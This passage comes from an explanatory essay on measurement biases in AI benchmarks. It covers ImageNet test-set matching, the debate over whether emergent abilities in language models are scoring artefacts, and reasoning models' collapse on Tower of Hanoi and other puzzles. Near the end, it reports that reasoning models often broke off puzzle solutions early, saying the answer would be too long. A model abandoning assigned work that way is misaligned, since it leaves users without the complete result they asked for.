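The n in the formula is the number of workers per photo. With 40 workers, the unfiltered share drops to 9% and the mean rises to 0.591. A test set of a million images matched on ten workers each would have the same flaw. This finite-sample bias comes from having only ten workers per photo, so it is easy to miss in a study with 10,000 images.

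### Measuring the photos again

The values of 2 in that example are only illustrative. To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed all the new images and some of the original ones to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. The new images had been 2 points ahead in the first readings and were now 4.5 points behind.

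Both figures are well above the 71% and 73% of 2019, probably because the second experiment hired only workers with good approval records, paid them more and put more images from the two test sets into each grid. Such changes could in principle have produced the gap as well. That is unlikely, since photos from both sets appeared in the same grids and the workers had no way to tell them apart. The team also ran three checks on the 2019 data alone:

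- They repeated the matching with fewer workers per photo. With no matching at all, models did 20.8 points worse on the candidates than on the original images. Matching on five workers cut this to 14 points and matching on ten cut it to about 12, and the gap was still shrinking at ten.
- They matched on five workers and kept the other workers' answers aside. In the readings used for matching, the copy had the same average frequency as the original, 0.71. In the answers they had kept aside, it had 0.69.
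- They first removed poor candidates, using answers that played no part in the matching, and then matched as before. The selected photos had nearly the same readings as without this step, but models scored about 3 points higher on them. If matching worked as intended, the quality of the pool would not matter.

The second check gives a gap of only 2 points, less than half the 4.5-point gap in the new data. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the 2019 experiment did not screen its workers, and that careless workers would shrink the difference between the averages without shrinking the effect on accuracy. But they concede that the old data has too few answers per photo to estimate the correction reliably. The checks establish that the bias was present in 2019, but the estimate of its size depends on the new measurements.

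### From 11.7 points to 3.6

The models that Engstrom and colleagues tested were, on average, 11.7 points less accurate on the new photos. The researchers then estimated, in three ways, how large this drop would have been if the new photos had had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones.

The simplest method was to reweight the new photos by their new readings. If, say, half of the original photos but only 30% of the new ones had frequencies above 0.9, each new photo in that range would count 5/3 times. This reduced the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. But reweighting by readings is a form of matching, and readings from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, so this estimate has the same bias to a smaller degree.

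To remove more of it, they used the jackknife, a general method for estimating a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the bias is c/40 with 40 workers, it is c/39 with 39, so c can be calculated from how much the estimate changes when one worker is left out. The method leaves out each worker in turn, averages the 40 results, subtracts the full estimate and multiplies the difference by 39. That gives 39 × (c/39 − c/40) = c/40, which is the bias. After this correction, the drop was 4.6 points. As workers were added, the estimates levelled off slightly more slowly than they would with a bias proportional to 1/n, so the jackknife probably corrected too little.

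The last method modelled the noise directly. The team looked for the distribution of true frequencies that would best reproduce the new readings after adding the random noise of 40 answers per photo. They then fitted a curve for how accuracy depends on true frequency. Combining the two gave an accuracy drop of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. The result changed little when they used fewer workers or more than four times as many parameters.

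Reweighting alone removes 6 of the 11.7 points and needs few assumptions, so at least half of the original drop came from the matching. The other 2 points of the correction are less certain because they depend on a statistical model of the remaining noise, and the margin of 1.5 does not account for possible errors in that model. Other papers have adopted the corrected figure, including *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020).

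### What explains the rest

Engstrom and colleagues name two other biases that their correction leaves out, both of which would shrink the gap further. First, some workers tick almost everything and others almost nothing, which adds noise that their model doesn't include. Second, the original photos had been approved by both the workers who helped to build ImageNet and those of 2019, while the new photos had been approved only by the 2019 workers. If the two groups had slightly different ideas of what counts as a throne, the original photos would satisfy both and the new ones perhaps only one. Nobody knows enough about the first round of judging to measure this effect.

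A photo's date may matter too. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) uses an automatic method to compare the two sets and notes that all the original images date from before 2012, while some of the new ones date from 2012 to 2014. The effect of the dates is a conjecture, and the paper gives no estimate of its size.

The labels are another possible cause of the drop in accuracy. ImageNet gives each photo a single correct label, even if the photo shows a desk with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse on it, all of which are ImageNet classes. A model that answers "screen" when the label is "desk" gets no credit. If the new photos are more cluttered, models will lose more points on them for correct answers. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) found more than one valid label on about 48%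 of the new images but only 16% of the originals. They scored 315 models on both sets. When only the original label counted, accuracy dropped by about 6 to 14 percentage points. When any valid label counted, it dropped by 0 to 11 points, and 78 models dropped by less than one point.

The figures of 48% and 16% probably exaggerate the difference, because the labels for the two sets came from different annotation projects. When the four builders of the new test set and two colleagues labelled samples of both sets by a single procedure, the figures were 34.4% and 30.0%, according to Anzaku and colleagues. Extra labels and selection frequency may also explain some of the same points, since workers may be less likely to select a cluttered photo, so it would be wrong to subtract both effects from the 11.7-point drop.

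That joint labelling was part of *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), which measured how well people do on the same test. Five of the researchers trained themselves on ImageNet's classes, wrote a 400-page labelling guide and then classified 1,000 images from each set, mixed together. Any valid label counted as correct for both people and models.

| | Original images | New images | Drop |
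|---|---|---|---|
| Five people (range) | 91.9–97.3% | 91.1–96.7% | −0.5 to 0.9 points |
| ResNet-50, a widely used model | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 points |
| Best model tested | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 points |

Three of the five people had reviewed labels for these images more than six months earlier, but the two who had never seen them also dropped by less than a point. One person scored 95.7% on the original images, about the same as the best model, but lost 0.9 points while the model lost 5.9, so high accuracy alone doesn't explain why people's scores fell so little.

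The human results do not contradict the correction. Shankar and colleagues measured the drop on the new set as it is, with its lower selection frequencies, so their figures of 5 to 8 points for models measure something different from the corrected drop of 3.6 points. The crowd workers' judgments show that the new photos were less clear than their builders had intended. This difference lowered the classifiers' accuracy but barely affected the trained labellers'.

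### What survives of the 2019 findings

The measured drop overstates how far scores would fall on a faithful copy of the old test. The best estimate of that fall is 3.6 points, and even that may include some bias. So the bias worked against the classifiers, as it had against the hot hand, and made the evidence that their scores did not carry over look about three times as strong as it was.

The claim that classifiers are fragile is better supported. Recht and colleagues argued that models do not cope reliably with images slightly harder than those in the old test. They also suspected that the annotation process had made the new images harder, and the re-analysis confirms this and identifies the step responsible. In Taori, Dave and colleagues' *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), all 78 standard models did worse on the new images than on the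 old. Training on far more data was the main thing that helped, but even the best models trained this way scored only about 2 percentage points higher on the new images than their accuracy on the old test predicted.

Harder images can by themselves produce the slope that the argument about overfitting partly relied on, which weakens that argument somewhat. Models gained 1.1 points on the new test for each point gained on the old one, which made later models look more robust. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues describe, the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between a classifier's skill and an image's difficulty. If all the images become harder by the same amount, enough to lower an 80% classifier to 69%, a 60% classifier falls to about 46%. The stronger one loses 11 points and the weaker one 14, for a slope of 1.14, although neither has overfitted. When Engstrom and colleagues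 corrected for selection frequency, the slope in their data fell from 1.13 to 1.01, plus or minus 0.09.

A slope of 1 means that later models lose about as much accuracy as earlier ones. Growing overfitting would push the slope below 1, and the corrected estimate allows for only a little of it. The stable ranking is separate evidence, and it has since held up in a harsher test. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) retrained the main ImageNet designs on a dataset of similar size but very different content, and the designs ranked in the same order.

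Neither result can reveal overfitting that adds the same amount to every model's accuracy drop, which would be part of the 3.6 points. To separate it from the other causes, researchers would need images that ImageNet's creators had collected with the original test set and then kept hidden. Recht and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks set aside such images, but they knew of none for ImageNet.

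## Emergent abilities: does the jump come from the score or from the model?

In the ImageNet dispute, the bias came from the choice of photos, while the dispute over emergent abilities is mostly about scoring. The same model answers can show a sudden jump or steady progress, depending on how researchers grade them.

### The claim and the reply

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They plotted the scores of several families of language models against the computation used to train them. On many tests, scores stay at the level of guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rise steeply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, released in 2020, scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The scores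 of Google's LaMDA models began to rise sharply at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

The claim attracted attention partly because, if useful abilities can appear without warning, so can dangerous ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that models often improve steadily and that the researcher's choice of score makes the improvement look sudden. They claimed only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, not that such abilities are impossible.

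Wei and colleagues had already warned that a score without partial credit might hide gradual progress. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests.

### Five tokens in a row

A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^L. Exact string match gives a point only for a perfect answer, so its average score is also p^L. For five tokens, the average scores are as follows.

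| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Accuracy on whole answers | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| .3 | 3.5 | .002 | 78% |
| .5 | 2.5 | .031 | 4% |
| .7 | 1.5 | .168 | almost none |
| .9 | 0.5 | .590 | almost none |

From each row to the next, p rises by the same amount and the average number of wrong tokens falls by exactly one. But accuracy rises by 3 points, then 14, then 42. A graph of accuracy is nearly flat and then climbs steeply, while a graph of wrong tokens is a straight line.

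Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent. If a model gets half of its answers entirely right and the other half entirely wrong, p is .5 and accuracy is 50%, rather than the 3% expected if tokens were independent. When errors cluster in this way, accuracy follows p more closely, so the distortion is smaller.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" assumes that a model's loss per token falls as a power of its number of parameters N. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and it equals (N/c)^α, where c and α are constants and α is negative. Accuracy on an answer of L tokens is then exp(−L(N/c)^α). The paper uses the power law only as an illustration.

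In this formula, if the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of model size, a longer answer moves the curve to the right without making it steeper, because multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as increasing c. ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of slides about the paper, has the equivalent formula exp(−Ae^(−αx)), where x is the logarithm of size and α is now positive. The answer's length affects only A, which sets the curve's position, while α sets its steepness. A one-token answer may start to improve in models smaller than any that researchers tested. With five tokens, the flat part of the curve moves into the tested range, and the ability seems to appear suddenly.

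Schaeffer and colleagues name three causes of apparent emergence:

- The score is curved, like exact string match, or stepped. An example of a stepped score is multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise.
- The test set is too small to measure the low scores of small models. Its resolution, the smallest nonzero score it can show, is one divided by the number of questions.
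- There are too few large models to show the shape of the climb.

A stepped score makes a benchmark average jump only if many questions flip from wrong to right at about the same model size. On a single question, the grade goes from 0 to 1 if the probability of the correct option rises from 24% to 26% while the strongest wrong option stays at 25%. But a benchmark averages over many questions, and if each one flips at a different model size, the average will rise smoothly. The score alone does not explain why many questions would flip at about the same size.

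### The tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues asked four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. They then regraded the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this score the models improved gradually with size.

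In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so a model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000 but has only one wrong token. This is a fair complaint about edit distance as a measure of skill, but Schaeffer and colleagues needed to know whether the rate of wrong tokens changes gradually, and edit distance measures that fairly directly.

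A more serious limit is the small number of models. The paper has no data between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold increase. Inside that gap, a smooth climb and a sudden one would look the same, so the experiment could not rule out a real jump. Berti and colleagues also note that the supposedly smooth curves have some irregularities, and that their fit to the formula was judged by eye.

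For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues mostly had only published scores. They turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, where LaMDA's outputs were available. They selected tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under a metric called multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which is based on the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct answer, so lower is better.

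Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photos. Their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photos with an error below a fixed cutoff rose suddenly. Another set classified handwritten characters, and its accuracy rose smoothly with size. When the researchers gave credit only for getting three characters in a row right, an ability seemed to emerge. These experiments show that a score can create a jump. The evidence on whether scores created the jumps in language models comes from GPT-3 and BIG-Bench.

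### What a score of zero can hide

If a model gets each token right with probability p = .3, it answers a five-token question correctly about once in 400 tries. On a 100-question test, it will score zero 78% of the time. With p of about .5, its true accuracy is 3%, and it will still score zero about 5% of the time. We therefore cannot be sure from a zero whether a model gets almost every token wrong or half of them right.

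This supports the refutation, because Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack, and a zero on a small test is weak evidence that they lack it. With 1,000 questions, the chance of scoring zero at p = .3 falls to 9%, and with 10,000 the model would get about 24 right. Schaeffer and colleagues generated additional arithmetic questions to test this. All four GPT-3 models scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

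The extra test questions show that the small models had some ability, but they don't change the size of the later jump. Low resolution can hide a few percentage points at the bottom of the curve, while the jump covers tens of points. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the new results on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 0.1% to 1% is the same as from 10% to 100%. Berti and colleagues point out that this makes the curve look smooth even though accuracy still rises from below 10% to nearly 100% among the larger models.

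Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that selection played a part. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families, which gives anyone looking for jumps many curves to choose from. The paper puts the total at about a million, but the three figures multiply to 88,000. A model guessing on 100 four-option questions would score at least 38%, against an expected 25%, more than 100 times in 88,000 tries. Such luck could explain some modest jumps, which would bias the evidence towards the original claim that abilities emerge suddenly. It cannot explain a rise to 80% in arithmetic, or jumps on the same tasks in more than one model family.

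### A fragile measure of emergence

To count emergent abilities across BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues used an emergence score from the benchmark's creators. The score is the difference between a model family's highest and lowest results, divided by the typical change from one model size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). It is negative if the lowest result comes from a larger model than the highest.

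Suppose four models of increasing size score .01, .02, .02 and .40. The changes are .01, 0 and .38, so the typical change is .01 and the emergence score is .39/.01 = 39. If the second model gets one more question right out of 100, the results become .01, .03, .02 and .40. The changes are then .02, −.01 and .38, the typical change is .02 and the emergence score is 19.5. One lucky answer from a model that can barely do the task has halved the emergence score, although the jump at the end is the same. If the first three models all score zero, the typical change is zero and the emergence score has no finite value, so a test set with low resolution can make emergence look extreme.

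Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100, though the passage that defines the score gives no cutoff. They suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might also qualify. At a cutoff of 20, the single extra answer in the example would decide whether the ability counts as emergent. They also give the sequence 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which looks like a jump to most people but has an emergence score of only 8.5.

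The emergence score also depends on the number of model sizes. If a family improves by equal steps, its score is the number of models minus one, which is 3 for four models and 9 for ten. With only three models there are two changes, and the score can never exceed 2, however large the jump. Google's PaLM family had three sizes, of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so the score could not have detected a jump in it.

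So the measure can overstate emergence where small models score near zero and miss it in model families with few sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues recognised that the score "only suggests emergence" and checked their result against a list of abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. Their best-known statistic comes from that list.

### More than 92% under two scores

According to that analysis, more than 92% of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appear under two scores, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. Emergent abilities appear under only four of the benchmark's 39 preferred scores. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that if the abilities were real, they should appear under all reasonable scores.

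The 92% means little without knowing what share of all tasks use those two scores. If they cover 60% of tasks, an emergent ability would be almost eight times as likely on a task with one of these scores as on any other task. If they cover 90%, it would be only 1.3 times as likely, and if they cover 92%, it would be equally likely.

The closest figure comes from *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which collected BIG-Bench results to see whether they could predict a model's performance. Ye, Fu and colleagues kept only the results whose preferred score was exact string match, multiple-choice grade or ROUGE-L-Sum, which measures the overlap between a model's text and reference texts. These three scores accounted for 93% of the results remaining at that stage.

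That figure is only an approximate base rate. It covers three scores instead of two and does not count them separately. It also counts results rather than tasks, where a result is one model's performance on one task in one set-up. Ye and colleagues had already removed the tasks that run as programs, which may use other scores more often. The two scores' share across all of BIG-Bench is therefore probably below 93%, by an unknown amount. But it may well be high enough for much of the 92% to reflect how common the two scores are.

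The count of four scores out of 39 has the same weakness. If three scores cover 93% of results, the other 36 share only 7%. If 100 emergent abilities were spread over the results at random, on average only seven would fall under those 36 scores, so at least 29 would have none. Most scores would therefore have no emergent abilities even if the choice of score had no influence on emergence.

The remaining 8% has also been misunderstood. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites Schaeffer and colleagues as finding that 8% of the abilities remain emergent despite the criticism. The 92% figure implies only that the other 8% appeared under two other scores, not that they would survive a change of score.

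A better test would keep the task fixed and change only how it is scored, because the number of tasks per score would then not matter. Schaeffer and colleagues ran this test on GPT-3 and LaMDA. The LaMDA result depends on whether the Brier score is a good measure of ability.

### Smooth scores can reward the wrong thing

A model can improve its Brier score, where lower is better, without learning anything about the questions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* gives an example with four options, each correct equally often. One model always gives the first option a probability of 1 and the others 0. It is right a quarter of the time and then scores 0. Otherwise it is wrong on two options, the one it chose and the correct one, and scores 1 + 1 = 2, so its average is 1.5. Another model always gives each option a probability of .25 and scores .75²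 + 3 × .25² = .75. That is half the first model's average, but neither model uses the question.

The example depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts say, so that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. One forecaster says 30% every day, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. Another says 90% before every rainy day and 60% before every dry one. She is badly calibrated, but anyone who knows her habits can tell exactly when it will rain. The average squared error is .21 for the first forecaster and .255 for the second, so the first scores better by this measure.

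Multiple-choice grade measures only discrimination, because it depends only on which option has the highest probability. The Brier score measures both discrimination and calibration. Models in a family could spread their probabilities more sensibly as they get larger, and their Brier scores would then improve smoothly long before any of them could tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers who gave the example tested this by training language models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and measuring them many times during training. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which included MMLU and a set of mathematics word problems, models of all three sizes stayed at the level of guessing until their training loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score on MMLU improved before that point, but not beyond the .75 that a model gets by giving every option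 the same probability. The average probability of the correct option also stayed at the level of guessing until then.

Scores started improving suddenly at a threshold, then climbed gradually as the loss continued to fall. The sudden start undermines the idea that a smooth score always shows steady progress from the beginning, but scores did not leap from no ability to full ability.

The same paper applies this reasoning to the LaMDA tasks. It calculates Brier scores of .25, .25, .1875 and .16 on the four tasks for a model that gives equal probabilities to all options, and concludes that only the largest LaMDA model did better. If so, the smooth curves mostly show small models approaching the level of guessing, and the ability still appears only at the largest size. But the researchers calculated these baselines by assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number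 of options, because one plotted value would otherwise be implausibly low. Schaeffer and colleagues' main text defines the Brier score only for questions with two outcomes. Without the division, the baselines would be different and the comparison would not hold.

Berti and colleagues add that one of the four tasks, on Swahili proverbs, showed no emergence under the original score either. Changing the score in the LaMDA test could therefore remove at most three jumps.

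Loss on the correct answer can mislead in a similar way. An earlier study by Xia and colleagues found that this loss falls smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. But loss on the wrong options was falling too, and the two losses began to separate only at the end of training. A smooth score is informative about multiple-choice ability only if it compares the correct option with the others.

Some scores that give partial credit are not smooth. Berti and colleagues list French-to-English translation among the tasks where a jump persists under partial credit. The score for that task was BLEU, which counts short sequences of words that a translation shares with a reference translation. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that BLEU falls steeply when the rate of wrong tokens rises only from 5% to 10%. A jump in BLEU is therefore not good evidence against their explanation that such jumps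 come from the score.

### When identical training gives different results

A graph of emergence usually shows one training run for each model size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models 200 times or more at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training data. In one task, they trained the models on addition with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed.

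The most common result jumped at one size, but the average and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. A graph with one run per size can show a jump that is partly luck. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next. If researchers train one model at each size, there is a 49% chance that the smaller one fails and the larger one succeeds, a 42% chance that both have the same result, and a 9% chance that the smaller one succeeds and the larger one fails. Zhao and colleagues did 250 runs per size on a counting task, and could pick out one seed that gave a sharp jump and another that gave nearly steady progress.

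To check whether the two groups came from all-or-nothing scoring, they also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, and the groups remained. This score is continuous but, like exact string match, depends on the worst-predicted token. Their experiment with MMLU is more convincing. They took a language model with half a billion parameters, replaced the weights in its last layers with random numbers 80 times, and continued training each version on news articles mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some runs scored near 0%, and the others scored 25% or more. The average loss also fell into separate groups (p < 0.001 in a test against a single-peaked distribution). A model three times as large scored at about the level of guessing or higher in every run.

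A score near 0% is worse than guessing and means the model failed to answer in multiple-choice form. The split in this experiment therefore mostly reflects whether a model had learned the test's format rather than how much it knew. But the split is a real difference in behaviour between models, and it remained under the smooth score.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, test the assumption behind the p^L model more directly. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to predict the next token in a repeated sequence of numbers. Because the answer is a single token, the p^L effect cannot arise, and the researchers measured that token's probability directly. The probability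 stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, at a point that varied from seed to seed.

They then looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens the model uses. By the time of the jump, several heads had gone from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the tokens that mattered. When they copied the new attention patterns into the model as it was just before the jump, the model largely gained the ability.

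These jumps happen during training, each on a single question. In larger models, the jump comes earlier on average and more seeds succeed. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds solved the number task. The change across model sizes is therefore closer to a gradual rise in the chance of success, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

Berti and colleagues describe two other studies with apparently opposite results. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that how much the models memorised changed sharply, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies increased, even when measured by loss. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition in any of the 12, only continuous and sometimes wavy curves. But if each family of models jumps at a different size, an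 average over thousands of models will be smooth, so Sun and Wang's result describes the typical trend and does not rule out a jump in any one family.

### Three questions about a jump

The word "emergent" combines several claims, and the evidence for them differs. One claim is that the change is sharp, which depends on the quantity researchers measure. For arithmetic in GPT-3, the number of wrong tokens fell gradually across the four model sizes, but for the number task in Pythia, the probability of a single token jumped. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a score can turn steady progress into a jump, but not every jump comes from the score. Researchers don't know how many of the 137 abilities on Wei's list are of each kind, because they have examined the models' internals for only a handful.

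A steep rise in accuracy can still be predictable if it follows a known formula. Berti and colleagues cite results for three-digit addition in which models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. Extending a straight line through the first two points, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives about 32% for the largest model. The formula exp(−L(N/c)^α) comes much closer. It implies that the negative logarithm of accuracy falls by a fixed factor each time the model grows by a given factor. The negative logarithm is 4.6 for the smallest model and 2.5 for the next, so it fell by a factor of 1.8 as size grew by a factor of 2.2. Continuing at that rate to 175 billion parameters gives 0.33, or an accuracy of 72%, without using the length of the answer.

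This success is weak evidence for the formula, because there are only three results and someone choosing a formula after seeing them can usually find one that fits. The forecast is also very sensitive to the lowest score. If the smallest model's true accuracy were 2% instead of 1%, the forecast would drop to 56%. Resolution therefore matters more for prediction than for describing the jump, because extrapolating from low scores is unreliable if the test can't measure them accurately.

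Ye and colleagues tested prediction more broadly by training a program to predict missing BIG-Bench results from the others. Their measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. When the missing results were scattered at random, R² was .94 for emergent tasks and .95 for the others, but this mostly required filling in gaps between similar results. R² fell to .70 when they withheld all results for the largest GPT-3 model, and to .15 when they withheld those for the largest PaLM model. The safety concern is about predicting what the next, larger model will do, which was much harder.

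Smaller models sometimes give no useful signal about how larger ones will perform. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 with one example in its prompt did no better than guessing, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training method might be at fault. PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, later scored well above guessing at 540 billion parameters, so GPT-3 may simply have been too small. Wei and colleagues found that loss improved on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks while the usual scores were still flat, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would start to rise.

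Whether a thresholded score matters to users depends on the use. Someone adding up invoices needs every digit to be right, so exact string match is the natural score. A jump in that score is a real change in how useful the model is to them, even if the rate of wrong tokens has been falling steadily. But a reader can often understand a translation with one wrong word, and a programmer who can test several attempts may need only one of them to work.

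ReFORM Reading Group makes a similar point, questioning whether the abilities people care about are smooth functions of the probability of each token. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the best score depends on what people want from the model, and said in 2023 that they knew of no studies on whether human judgments of quality have thresholds of this kind. The same issue arises when models seem to lose an ability abruptly, as on puzzles beyond a certain length.

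For five-token answers, a model with per-token accuracy p = .9 is right 59% of the time, and it needs p of about .98 to be right 90% of the time. That improvement reduces edit distance from 0.5 wrong tokens per answer to 0.1. Going from p = .3 to p = .5 reduces it by more, from 3.5 to 2.5, but raises accuracy only from 0.2% to 3%. A user would notice the improvement from .9 to .98 immediately and would probably never notice the one from .3 to .5. A developer trying to forecast the next model has more reason to watch the improvement from .3 to .5, because it comes while there is still time to prepare.

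## Reasoning collapse and all-or-nothing scoring

In the dispute over emergent abilities, critics argued that strict scoring had made steady improvement look like a sudden jump. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a sudden fall under an equally strict score in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Some researchers had taken these models' high scores on mathematics benchmarks as a sign of a general ability to reason. The Apple team found that accuracy dropped almost to zero once puzzles passed a certain size, and suggested that current methods face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

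### The puzzles and the collapse

The team chose puzzles because they could raise the difficulty step by step and avoid benchmark questions that the models might have seen in training. There were four:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as storage. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
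- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a target pattern.

The reasoning models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model gave 25 answers per puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek had a limit of 64,000 tokens. A simulator then checked the moves in each answer. A solution did not have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

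On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. On River Crossing, most failed once there were three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

### How a small error rate produces a cliff

Suppose a model makes each Hanoi move correctly with a fixed probability p, whatever the size of the puzzle. An answer of L moves is then entirely correct with probability p^L, as with the multi-token answers in the emergence dispute.

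| Disks | Moves | Perfect answers at 99.9% per move | Perfect answers at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | almost none |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so it roughly squares the chance of success. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle is .77 with eight disks, .60 with nine and .36 with ten. Accuracy plotted against the number of disks falls steeply, although the model is equally good at each move at every size. A sharp fall in accuracy is therefore not evidence by itself that reasoning has broken down. The small samples exaggerate the effect, because a model with a true accuracy of 1% would get all 25 answers wrong 78% of the time.

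### Answers that ran out of room

A measurement is censored when the instrument's limit hides the true value, as when a bathroom scale that stops at 150 kg shows 150 for anyone heavier. A puzzle answer is censored if it hits the output limit. If that happens after 3,000 correct moves, the model has shown it can make at least 3,000, but all-or-nothing scoring gives it a zero. This bias makes the model look worse than it is and so favours the refutation.

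Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that output limits explained much of the collapse. An earlier version of the reply assumed that models must write out the whole list again after every move, which put the limit at six or seven disks, just where the models were failing. Lawsen corrected this after readers objected. At about ten tokens per move, a list for eight disks takes 2,550 tokens and a list for 12 disks takes 40,950. The list exceeds the 64,000-token limit only at 13 disks, well above the point of collapse.

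The working also uses tokens. The prompt told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution, and two lists for 12 disks would take 81,900 tokens. Some failures at 12 disks may therefore be censored, but at eight disks there was room for 25 lists. Shojaee and colleagues dropped sizes above 12 from their revised paper. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), other researchers gave models only 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi, saw no answers cut off, and concluded that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

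Lawsen's remaining argument is that models stop early by themselves. In one replication, a model broke off its list with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using six models and puzzles of two to 12 disks. The share of failed answers in which the model gave up because it expected the solution to be too long was 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for DeepSeek-R1, the two models the Apple team had studied most closely, but only 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

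These shares are uncertain because AI judges did the sorting. Compared with human annotators, the judges missed 20% of the cases and wrongly flagged 21% of the others. A model that stops early might also have failed if it had continued. The same researchers retrained a smaller model on worked examples that contained no such worries about length. At seven disks, the share of answers with these worries fell from 63% to 34%, but the number of correct answers rose only from one in 30 to two in 30. This suggests that stopping early was not the main obstacle, at least for that model.

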